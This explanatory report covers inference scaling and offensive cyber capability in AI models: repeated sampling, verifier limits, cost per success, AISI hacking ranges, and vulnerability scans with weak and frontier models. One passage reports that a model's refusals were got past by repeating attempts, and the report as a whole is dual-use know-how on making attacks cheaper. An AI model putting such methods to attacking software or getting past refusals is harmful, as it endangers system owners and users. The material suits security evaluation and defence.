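In models of this size, up to 32 billion parameters, reinforcement learning mostly reduces the number of attempts needed to solve a problem, for example from dozens to one or two. Someone with a good verifier and a large budget can therefore get much of the benefit from an older base model, and may solve more problems with it. These experiments don't show what the far larger training runs at the leading AI companies add.

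### Letting attempts share their drafts

Repeated sampling normally keeps attempts separate. In *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026) improve small models' results by letting parallel attempts exchange drafts. Their method aims to draw each whole answer with probability proportional to p^α, where p is the model's probability of giving that answer and α is usually above 1. When α is 4, an answer twice as probable as another should come up 16 times as often.

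A high α favours the answers to which the model assigns the highest probability, but can leave the search stuck with an early mistake. A low α explores more widely but gives worse final answers. The method therefore runs several copies at different values of α, and each copy keeps rewriting parts of its draft. Neighbouring copies swap drafts whenever the copy with the lower α has found a more probable one, and sometimes when it hasn't. The final answer comes from the copy with the highest α, so the method needs no verifier.

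With Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, the results came close to those of GPT-5.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-9B with shared drafts | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 85.9% | 85.4% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (mathematics) | 93.3% | 95.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 84.9% | 84.6% |

GPT-5 was a frontier model in 2025 but isn't one now, so the small model caught up with an earlier frontier. Most of the small model's performance also came from its training, since it already scored between 77.6% and 84.3% on the same three tests with ordinary sampling and two simpler methods.

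The method's own contribution is easier to see with Qwen3-8B, an older model. On the programming problems, the method raised the score from 48.1% to 58.4%, while a single copy using the same amount of computing reached 54.9%. On AIME, copies that swapped drafts scored 78.3%, compared with 76.7% for copies that worked separately. Sharing drafts therefore gives a modest advantage over other uses of the same amount of computing. It also relies on the model's own judgments of plausibility, so it can't correct a mistake that the model rates as more plausible than the right answer.

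### Wrong answers that pass the test

A weak model with any chance of solving a problem will eventually succeed if it can make enough attempts and a perfect verifier checks them, but with an imperfect verifier, its success rate can hit a ceiling that more attempts won't raise. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024, first titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*) measured this with two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each task has a small original set of tests and a much more thorough set that other researchers added later. The original tests served as the verifier, and the thorough ones showed whether the accepted programs were correct.

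The models included GPT-4o, several Llama models and Cohere's Command models. Each wrote at least 200 programs for every HumanEval task and 50 for every MBPP task. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. One such program, meant to return the positive numbers in a list, turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers. Others failed on an empty list or were too slow for large inputs.

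Simple arithmetic explains part of this pattern. Suppose that 1% of a model's attempts are right, 4% are wrong but pass the test, and the test rejects the other 95%. The first accepted answer is then right 20% of the time. More attempts make it more likely that the test accepts something, but they don't change that proportion. Within 10 attempts, there is an 8% chance that the test accepts a right answer first and a 32% chance that it accepts a wrong one first. Within 100 attempts, the chances are about 20% and 80%.

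In general, let p be the share of attempts that are right, and f the share of wrong attempts that the test accepts. If the test accepts every right answer, the first accepted answer is right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

The table shows this ceiling for models of different ability.

| Chance that one attempt is right | Test accepts 4% of wrong answers | Accepts 1% | Accepts 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
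| 50% | 96% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 74% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 20% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |

A test that is nearly perfect for a strong model can be almost useless for a weak one, even if their wrong answers are equally hard to detect. To keep the same ceiling, the test's error rate has to fall roughly in proportion to the model's success rate. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weak models also write more fragile programs because they understand the tasks less well.

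A weak model can't match a strong one by resampling if the strong model's success rate on a single attempt is above the weak model's ceiling. Stroebl and colleagues found this was true of many weaker models compared with GPT-4o. But much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, and better tests would raise the ceiling. In the example where 1% of answers are right and 4% are wrong but accepted, a second test that catches 96% of those wrong answers raises the ceiling from 20% to 86%. The second test has to detect different mistakes, because running the same one again would accept the same wrong programs.

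The share of accepted answers that are wrong also grows with the number of attempts when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks are like the example, and on the other half the model is right in 50% of attempts and wrong but accepted in 1%. After one attempt per task, 9% of the accepted answers are wrong. After many attempts, 41% are wrong, because the easy tasks finish early and the later answers come from the hard ones.

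Stopping early can therefore be best if wrong answers do harm. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a value of 1 and subtracted 4 for an accepted wrong one. For all four models in this part of the experiment, the best limit was five attempts or fewer, even if attempts cost nothing. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts.

This applies to someone who has to use the first accepted answer. Someone who can examine more candidates is better off, because 100 attempts in the example produce five accepted answers on average, one right and four wrong, and only those five need checking. False alarms arise in the same way when models scan software for security flaws.

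Rejecting right answers does less harm than accepting wrong ones. If a test rejects half of the right answers, the model needs twice as many attempts, but the ceiling on accuracy falls only slightly when wrong answers seldom pass. This ceiling doesn't apply to formal mathematics, because a proof checker accepts no invalid proofs, though someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended problem.

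### Choosing without an automatic check

Many tasks have no test suite or proof checker. A majority vote can still select an answer for these tasks, but it works only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model gives the right answer in 20% of attempts and the same wrong answer in 30%, a vote over 1,000 attempts will almost certainly choose the wrong answer. Voting therefore can't help a model that is right once in a thousand attempts, the case where repeated sampling would matter most.

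Researchers can also train a model, called a *learned verifier*, to score solutions. Some verifiers score each step and guide the search while the other model is still solving the problem. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that, guided by a verifier, a model with 1 billion parameters outscored one with 405 billion on 500 problems from MATH. On both these problems and the harder AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The best method depended on the small model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem. These results don't reflect the small model's ability alone, because the verifier adds what it has learned about good solutions.

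Learned verifiers can fail when they have more attempts to choose from. Suppose a verifier gives its highest score to every right answer and to one wrong answer in a thousand. If a model is right once in 10,000 attempts, then for each right answer there will be about ten wrong ones with the same score. This may be why the best selection method in *Large Language Monkeys* gained less than one point between 100 and 10,000 attempts.

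Snell and colleagues ran into a similar problem with a verifier they trained on a public collection of human judgements about another model's solutions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers was enough to expose the verifier's weaknesses, probably because their model made different mistakes from the other one. They then made new training data by having their model finish a solution many times from each step and counting how often it reached the right answer. A verifier that works well for one model may therefore need retraining for another.

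A strong general model can be a much better judge. When Hasan and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to grade olympiad proofs, a panel of former medallists agreed with it on 48 of 50. With a sample this small, the true disagreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Even a very good grader can be too unreliable to pick out rare successes. If a grader accepted every correct proof and 4% of incorrect ones, 96% of the proofs it accepted would be correct for a model that succeeds half the time, but only 20% for one that succeeds 1% of the time.

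A strong judge also adds to the cost. In the earlier price comparison, the weak model cost $0.10 an attempt and succeeded 1% of the time, so each success cost $10, against $40 for the strong model. If grading each answer costs $0.50, the weak model's cost per success rises to $60, and it makes more sense to have a strong model do the task itself.

A cheap first test can reduce the number of answers that need grading. If it accepts the one right answer and four wrong ones from every 100 attempts, only five need grading, and the weak model's cost per success is $12.50. If a person has to check those five at $20 each, the cost is $110. At a success rate of 0.1%, with the test still accepting wrong answers on 4% of attempts, the person has to check 41 candidates for each success, and the cost rises to $920. Checking can therefore cost far more than the attempts. Where each check takes weeks of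 laboratory work, as it can in biology, time may be a tighter limit than money.

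## Controlled tests of hacking ability at different budgets

Attackers can often check easily whether a hack has worked, because success gives them access or data they didn't have before. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that this and the money attackers can make leave hacking well suited to repeated attempts. Evaluators have tested this idea on practice exercises, simulated networks and software with known flaws.

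### Longer attempts

An evaluator with a bigger budget can pay for more attempts or let each attempt run longer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, and the security company Irregular tried longer attempts. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how each tested models released through November 2025 on part of its private set of hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. A model can't hold that much text at once, so the testers' software condensed the history of each attempt as it ran.

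In AISI's tests, the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Newer models kept improving at the highest budgets, while older ones improved less. Many earlier models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, and extra tokens mostly added to the cost of their failed attempts.

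As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling of the token budget. If the trend continued, the model would need about 650 million tokens to reach 50%.

Single attempts were still affordable. At the 50-million limit, AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and never more than $60. Irregular paid from under $1 per attempt for easy tasks to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest. AISI cautions that it made too few attempts to measure success rates precisely, and that METR's results suggest the trend may not hold for all software tasks.

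### The cheapest cutoff, measured

As with the older solvers, the attempts most likely to succeed don't always have the lowest cost per success, so AISI and Irregular also plotted that cost for difficult tasks at different budgets. It was high when attempts were too short to succeed, fell as the budget grew, and then rose again. AISI attributes the rise to attempts that have already gone wrong, where extra tokens only prolong the failure. The budget with the lowest cost per success is the best cutoff in restart theory, here measured on AI agents.

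AISI's illustrative model shows how much the two goals can differ. If its success rates apply to one particular task and every attempt uses its whole budget, 2-million-token attempts use an average of 40 million tokens per success, while 50-million-token attempts use 167 million. Twenty-five short attempts use as many tokens as one long attempt, but they have a 72% chance of at least one success, compared with 30% for the long attempt.

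A logarithmic curve has a simple best cutoff. Let t₀ be the smallest budget at which the model ever succeeds, and let the success rate at budget t be

F(t) = b·ln(t/t₀)

where b is a constant. The ratio t/F(t) is lowest when F(t) equals t times its own slope. The slope is b/t, so this happens when ln(t/t₀) = 1, or t = 2.72·t₀. In the example, t₀ is about 1 million tokens and the best cutoff is just under 3 million. Only about 8% of attempts succeed at that point, but each success takes about 37 million tokens.

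As with METR's tasks, the conclusion changes if the rates are averages over tasks that differ in difficulty, because short attempts might then never solve the harder ones. Some of the tasks that AISI's models solved late may be too hard for short attempts. To find out, an evaluator would have to compare one attempt of 50 million tokens with five fresh attempts of 10 million tokens each on the same task. AISI's published curves show only what happens as single attempts get longer.

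### Open-weight models on short tasks and long attacks

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models from China with closed models, which only their developers can run. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, at all four difficulty levels. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

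AISI repeated the comparison on its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, twenty times the earlier budget. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

The open-weight models did worse on a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network in which a model must carry out a multi-step attack. The range, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wasn't a frontier model for hacking even when it came out.

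Combining the two kinds of test, AISI estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. For models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The models' safeguards made little difference. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals.

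The open-weight models were also much cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, while DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. A full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, DeepSeek V4-Pro costs less per success than Opus if it succeeds more than 1.4% as often, because $1.19 is 1.4% of $85. GLM-5.2 would have to succeed more than 54% as often.

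These ratios can't be used to compare the cost of a complete attack, because neither Opus model had completed the range, even in the $85 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the first version AISI tested finished 3 of 10 runs and a newer one finished 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished 3 of 10.

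If a strong model finishes 30% of its runs at $85 each, each completed attack costs $283. A model that costs $1.19 a run would need to finish 0.42% of its runs to match that. Ten failed runs can't rule this out, since even a model that finishes a quarter of its runs would fail ten in a row about 6% of the time. The point where the runs stop is more informative. If the cheaper model always reached step 11, it would need to get each of the other 21 steps right about 77% of the time to finish 0.42% of its runs. At 50% per step, it would finish once in 2.1 million runs, at a cost of about $2.5 million.

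AISI couldn't tell from the runs whether the models stalled because they lacked a particular hacking skill or because they lost track of what they were doing in a long task. If the length of the task was the problem, saving the state of the network and starting fresh attempts from step 11 might get a model further, but this wouldn't help a model that lacked the skill.

### What $36 of computing adds

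Attackers can use a computing budget for more than repeating the same attempt. Wei and colleagues tested five uses of a small budget with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model much less capable than the best models at the time. Their main test set was 36 exercises from a hacking competition for high school students. In each exercise, the model has to find a hidden piece of text. Given one attempt per exercise, with up to 20 rounds of interaction, the model solved 58% on average.

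The budget was eight hours on one H100 (a high-end AI chip), at a cost of less than $36. Within this budget, the best method raised the success rate by more than 40% relative to the starting point, to above 80%. The only outside information the model received was whether it had found the text, with no hints or help from a stronger model.

Letting the model try up to ten times brought large gains, though each additional attempt helped less. Allowing more rounds within an attempt also helped, but the model often got stuck repeating the same command. The most effective method was to have the model read its last failed attempt and rewrite its own instructions before trying again. This adds one short step per attempt, and it beat plain repetition at the same number of attempts. A tester who measures only pass@k with fixed instructions can therefore underestimate what an attacker would achieve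 with the same number of attempts.

The team also trained the model on 33 records of its own successes on a separate set of exercises. After five passes through the records, it did better on the test exercises at every number of attempts. After ten passes, its answers had become less varied, and it did worse when it had many attempts. Reinforcement learning had the same side effect in the mathematics experiments.

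Repetition works here because every attempt starts from the same state. Wei and colleagues contrast this with systems where earlier attempts affect later ones, such as a login page that locks an account after several failures. They assume an attacker gets only one attempt on such a system. The attacker can still prepare by training the model or improving its workflow on similar tasks, but preparation takes more computing power than repetition and brought smaller gains within the $36 budget.

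These results come from a small set of easy exercises. They show that a small budget can substantially improve a model's performance on tasks it already solves more than half the time, but not whether it would help much on tasks the model almost never solves.

### Carrying lessons from one attempt to the next

In *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing*, Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026) had models collect lessons over a much longer period. Their system, EvoHunt, keeps a "playbook", a set of text files with advice on how to search a program for security flaws. The playbook starts empty, and three agents work to improve it. One searches a program using the current playbook, a second compares the first agent's findings with a publicly known flaw, and a third edits the playbook to address what went wrong. The system keeps an edit only if the new version does better on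 the next set of programs.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the open-weight GLM-5.1 each wrote a playbook based on 813 serious flaws published between 2023 and 2025. The team then tested the playbooks on 371 flaws published in the first four months of 2026. Two much smaller open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, used these playbooks with some added guidance to help them follow the advice. For the small models, the table shows results with GLM-5.1's playbook, which helped both of them most. The costs are rough because they are the median cost of one search multiplied by the number of searches.

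| Model | Flaws found, no playbook | Flaws found, with playbook | Of these, with a working exploit | Cost per flaw found | Cost per working exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 23 | 23 | $32 | $32 |
| GLM-5.1 | 36 | 42 | 31 | $14 | $19 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 9 | 24 | 15 | $12 | $20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 | 17 | 7 | $11 | $27 |

With a playbook written by GLM-5.1, both small models found more flaws than GPT-5.4 did without one. They also found flaws slightly more cheaply than GLM-5.1 did. This cost advantage disappears for *exploit development*, or turning a flaw into a working attack. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was the cheapest at finding flaws but cost more per working exploit than GLM-5.1.

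Writing both playbooks took a month and about $1,400 in subscriptions. Anyone with a finished playbook can reuse it at almost no extra cost, so a strong model's experience can keep helping weak models after the strong model has stopped working on the problem. GPT-5.4's playbook left many decisions to the reader's judgement and raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's count only from 4 flaws to 7. GLM-5.1's playbook suited a weaker model better because it spelled out what to check at each stage.

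The gains from the playbooks are modest when measured in attempts. If all the flaws were equally hard, Qwen3.6-27B could have gone from 9 to 24 with three attempts at each and no playbook. Three attempts would probably have found fewer because the flaws differ in difficulty, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this. They also made only one playbook per model, and GLM-5.1's rise from 36 to 42 is small enough to be chance.

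False alarms remained common. The team checked samples of the serious-looking findings that didn't match the known flaw. With GLM-5.1's playbook, about 26% of the sampled findings from Qwen3.6-27B and 65% of those from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B were false. With GPT-5.4 using its own playbook, none of the 25 they checked was false. Some unmatched findings were real flaws that the test wasn't looking for, so the scores understate how much the models found.

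### A group of cheap models

Using several models to find flaws can be cheaper than running the best one repeatedly. *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested 50 models on 50 publicly known flaws, running each model ten times on each flaw, for 25,000 runs in total. The best single model found an average of 26.7 flaws in one pass and needed $41 of repeated scanning to have at least an 80% chance of finding 45 or more. A group of cheap models reached the same target for less than $1.

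Part of the saving may come from lower prices alone, but a group of models can also help if its members miss different flaws. Suppose that one model finds a certain kind of flaw in 1% of its runs and another finds it in 50%, and that the rates are reversed for a second kind. Either model alone needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of finding the kind of flaw it usually misses. If the two take turns, ten runs in total are enough for either kind. Older solvers benefited from mixing search strategies for the same reason. Taking turns would not help two models with the same weaknesses.

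The choice of flaws makes the result look better than it would on ordinary software. The researchers wanted to study unreliable detection, so they picked flaws that models find on some runs and miss on others. This leaves out the flaws that models never find. If a fifth of the flaws in a more typical set of 50 were out of reach for every model in the group, the group could find at most 40 and could not reach 45 at any budget.

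Even on the chosen flaws, results varied more between repeated runs than they would if each run succeeded independently with the predicted probability. Using that probability in the formula for many attempts would therefore overestimate the chance of success. The dollar figures also compare how many known flaws the models found, which is easy to count from an existing list. In software without such a list, someone also has to check the false alarms, which could easily cost more than $41.

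### When 33 times the computing finds nothing new

Fuzzing is an older way of looking for flaws by brute repetition. A fuzzer feeds a program millions of slightly altered inputs and checks for signs of a security failure, which serve as its verifier. In *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs*, Team Atlanta, which won a US government competition for automated security systems, describes the results of giving a leading fuzzer called Jazzer much more computing power.

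The test set had 54 flaws in 22 Java projects. The fuzzer Jazzer first ran on 3 processor cores for 12 hours per target, then on 50 cores for 24 hours, about 33 times as much computing. It exploited 8 flaws both times. The larger run reached the vulnerable code for 29 flaws instead of 26, but couldn't turn any of the extra three into a working exploit. On half the targets, Jazzer reached 95% of its final code coverage within the first 15 minutes.

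Most of the remaining flaws required inputs with a particular structure, which random changes almost never produce. The chance of success per input was so close to zero that trying 33 times as many inputs made no visible difference.

Adding language models to fuzzing exploited more flaws. Team Atlanta's system, Gondar, uses model agents to work out what kind of input a program expects, and passes their suggestions to the fuzzer. It exploited 27 of the 54 flaws for $182 with GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, and 35 for $392 with the open-weight GLM-5. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the test, it exploited 41. The large fuzzing run exploited 8 and cost $3,264. Seven flaws were exploited only when the agents and the fuzzer worked together, usually because an agent's input was nearly right and the fuzzer's rapid changes corrected it.

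So a weak model can be enough to make repetition worthwhile, provided it supplies the understanding the rest of the search lacks. GPT-5-nano cost about $7 per exploited flaw, GLM-5 about $11, and the flagship models between $66 and $74. The best flagship configuration exploited six more flaws than GLM-5 but cost well over $2,000 more, or around $400 for each extra flaw. That may be worth paying for someone who needs one of those six, but not for someone who wants any flaw they can get.

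### The latest frontier models

Newer frontier models have solved tasks that earlier ones failed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers 226 challenges on current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on the easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the highest category, Elite.

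On a separate set of long, multi-stage attacks, the average success rate was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for Astra. If every scenario had been equally hard for Sol, seven attempts would have given it an 89% chance of solving any given one. But Astra solved one scenario that no OpenAI model had solved before, so Sol probably couldn't have closed the whole gap through repeated attempts.

A better model doesn't always cost less per success. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Sol's cost per success was about the same as GPT-5.5's or slightly higher. Astra's cost per success was lower than Sol's because its successful runs were substantially cheaper at the same assumed price per token and it failed less often.

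The newer model hardly improved on one kind of task, evading detection. Irregular measured a success rate of 52% for GPT-6 Astra and 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Evasion matters a great deal for repeated attempts on live networks, where a detected failure can spoil the next attempt. If the real chances were similar, an attacker using GPT-6 Astra would stay undetected through five attempts only about 4% of the time.

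AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes the first use of the hardest range AISI has built, a simulated company network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models.

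The cost also fell quickly from one model to the next. As Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported, GPT-6 Astra's median solution took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and $168. The fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. With a success on every run, the cost per success is simply the cost of a run. (Twelve out of twelve doesn't prove perfect reliability, since a model with a 78% success rate would manage that about one time in twenty.)

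Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives several reasons to interpret the result cautiously. The network had automated defences but no people watching and responding. It was smaller than most company networks. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold inside. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, so its failures don't show the limit of its ability.

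Falling frontier prices make it harder for weak models to compete on cost. A DeepSeek V4-Pro run cost $1.19 on the easier range. At that price per run, a model would have to succeed 0.28% of the time on Zero Energy to match GPT-6 Astra's cost per success, and 0.71% of the time to match GPT-6.2 Astra's. AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for the three OpenAI models. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind, one with abilities similar to GPT-6.2 Astra's would arrive between March and June 2027. But AISI warned in July that the lag it had measured doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models have made since April 2026.

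## Real software, real attacks and the claim that only frontier models pose cyber risk

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, because it considered the model too good at hacking for general release. Restricting the model protects everybody for a while if only a frontier model can find and exploit flaws in important software. But if weaker models can do the same with more attempts, attackers don't need it, and the restriction mostly affects defenders without access. The evidence supports different conclusions for vulnerability discovery, exploit development and full network intrusions.

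### The case for restricting Mythos Preview

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic searched widely used programs for unknown flaws. The team put a copy of a program on an isolated computer and asked an agent, in about a paragraph, to find a security flaw. The agent read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. Each agent focused on a different file so that hundreds of them wouldn't report the same flaw, and the search began with the files the model had rated most likely to contain one. A final agent checked the reports. This is repeated sampling with a strong model, and it moves on to a new file after each attempt, much like Reset-and-Discard.

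A thousand attempts to find flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000. The worst flaw they found was 27 years old and lets an attacker crash a machine over the network. They also produced several dozen other findings. The attempt that found the worst flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which attempt that would be. Several hundred attempts on FFmpeg, a program that handles video, cost roughly $10,000 and found a 16-year-old flaw that years of automated testing had missed.

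Mythos Preview improved on earlier models most in exploit development. Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when the team repeated the experiment. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight, and had a complete, working exploit by the next morning.

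The strongest claim this evidence allows is that Mythos Preview let untrained people do work that had needed experts, and that no affordable number of attempts with an earlier model would have achieved the same. Carlini and colleagues make a more limited claim. They expect models with similar abilities to become widely available and describe the restricted release as a head start for defenders.

### Finding flaws with weaker models

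Within two days of the announcement, Stanislav Fort disputed how much of this work needed a frontier model in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort founded AISLE, a security company whose system finds and repairs flaws using models from several developers. He concludes that the system around a model matters more than the model, and AISLE gains if customers believe this. His experiments are still informative, partly because he published the models' full responses and reported results that weaken his case.

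In FreeBSD, another operating system, Mythos Preview had found a 17-year-old flaw that lets anyone on the internet take full control of certain file servers. Fort extracted the faulty function, added a short explanation of where its input comes from, and gave it to eight models, each in a single request without tools. All eight found the flaw. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters for each token and costs $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, worked out the whole problem in one attempt, but Qwen3 32B classified the code as safe.

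Isolating the function removes most of the search. A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, an online discussion of the test, compared it to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding it in a haystack. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated? Yes and no* similarly objects that the models received detailed context and hints about what to look for.

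A reader then gave the *repaired* FreeBSD function to one of the small models, which still reported a flaw. Fort repeated this with six models, running each three times on each version. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty version, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired version. Five of the six models made this mistake at least once.

At those rates, a scan of a large program would be useless without further checking. If one function in a thousand had a flaw, there would be about 666 false reports for each real flaw. The rate of false reports would probably be lower on ordinary code, because a repaired function looks much more suspicious than most. But repeated sampling can't fix this kind of error, since three of the models gave the same wrong answer every time.

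In *System Over Model*, Fort responded to the objection about the search by scanning whole kernels, the core programs of operating systems. A simple program sent every source file in FreeBSD's kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, to GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest model in OpenAI's range. One request per file had the model write a short briefing, and another had it look for flaws. Several rounds of sceptical review followed, to filter out false findings. The model could search the code for particular words but couldn't run anything.

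The FreeBSD scan took ten hours. That scan, a scan of OpenBSD's kernel and tests of six models on known flaws cost under $100 in total. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review, and Fort examined the best 30 to 40 more closely using coding assistants. Several were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one bug in the file-sharing code, and AISLE reported a roughly 26-year-old memory error to FreeBSD's security team, which had not yet decided how serious it was.

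The $100 therefore paid for a list of candidates. If an expert charges $100 an hour and needs an hour for each of 35 candidates, checking them costs $3,500. Coding assistants also usually run on much stronger models than GPT-5.4-nano. The experiment shows that a very weak model can do a large part of the work by narrowing 35,000 files to a few dozen suspicions worth an expert's time, but the expert still has to check them.

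Three open-weight models were in both of Fort's tests on the FreeBSD flaw. Given only the relevant function, they found the flaw in 9 of 9 runs but wrongly reported one in the repaired version in 4 of 9. In the scanner, which gave them the whole 1,653-line file and reviewed their findings, they found the flaw in 6 of 9 runs and made 1 false report in 9. The samples are tiny, but the change is in a useful direction. Repeated scans can make up for missed flaws, but they can't correct a model that always reports a flaw in safe code. If each scan has a two-in-three chance of finding a flaw, three independent scans will find it 96% of the time.

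The scanner also has a ceiling. Fort tried it on 15 flaws that AISLE's commercial system had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. It detected only a handful reliably, and none of the models detected some of the others. (This result suits AISLE too, because the scanner is free and the commercial system isn't.)

In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort later counted three publicly recorded FreeBSD flaws each for AISLE and Anthropic in the same release cycle. AISLE cites results like these as evidence that defenders don't need expensive models. But the count includes only public findings. In April, over 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched, and Anthropic was keeping their details secret.

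Fort's tests used only three or four runs per model, while the security researcher Sean Heelan used a hundred in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*. Heelan had already found a flaw in the Linux kernel's file-sharing code, and he gave the relevant code to OpenAI's o3, a frontier model in spring 2025. The model found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs and made 28 false reports. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found it in 3 of 100 runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none.

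At o3's rate, 36 runs give a 95% chance of finding the flaw, along with about ten false reports. When Heelan included much more of the surrounding code, o3 found the flaw in only 1 run of 100, so the same chance would require about 300 runs. o3 also found a serious, previously unknown flaw. So even a frontier model of that time depended on repetition, and narrowing down the code in advance helped about as much as doing eight times as many runs.

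Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, could not determine how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in credits during this period, so the rise could have come from a better model or from many more attempts with older ones.

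The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, had reportedly used several AI scanners on it before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and made four false reports. Perhaps Mythos Preview was no better than the earlier tools at this task, or perhaps they had left very little to find. In either case, weaker models had already found most of the flaws that Mythos Preview could have found.

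Stronger models had more of an advantage on Firefox. Anthropic had sent Mozilla, which makes Firefox, 112 bugs found with Opus 4.6, and Mozilla later worked with Mythos Preview. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, a security version of GPT-6 Astra, still produced evidence of 81 further flaws that Mozilla rated as highly severe. Some of those flaws may be in newer code, but the earlier models probably missed others.

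The claim that only frontier models pose a risk is therefore false for vulnerability discovery. Weak models can find unknown flaws in important software very cheaply if somebody checks their reports. Frontier models find more, and their reports take less work to check. Epoch AI attributes Mythos Preview's low rate of false reports partly to its skill at exploit development, which lets it confirm that a flaw is real by writing a working exploit.

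### Turning a flaw into an exploit

Exploit development also suits repeated attempts, because an attacker can test exploits on a private copy of the software and see immediately whether they work. But weaker models can have very low success rates.

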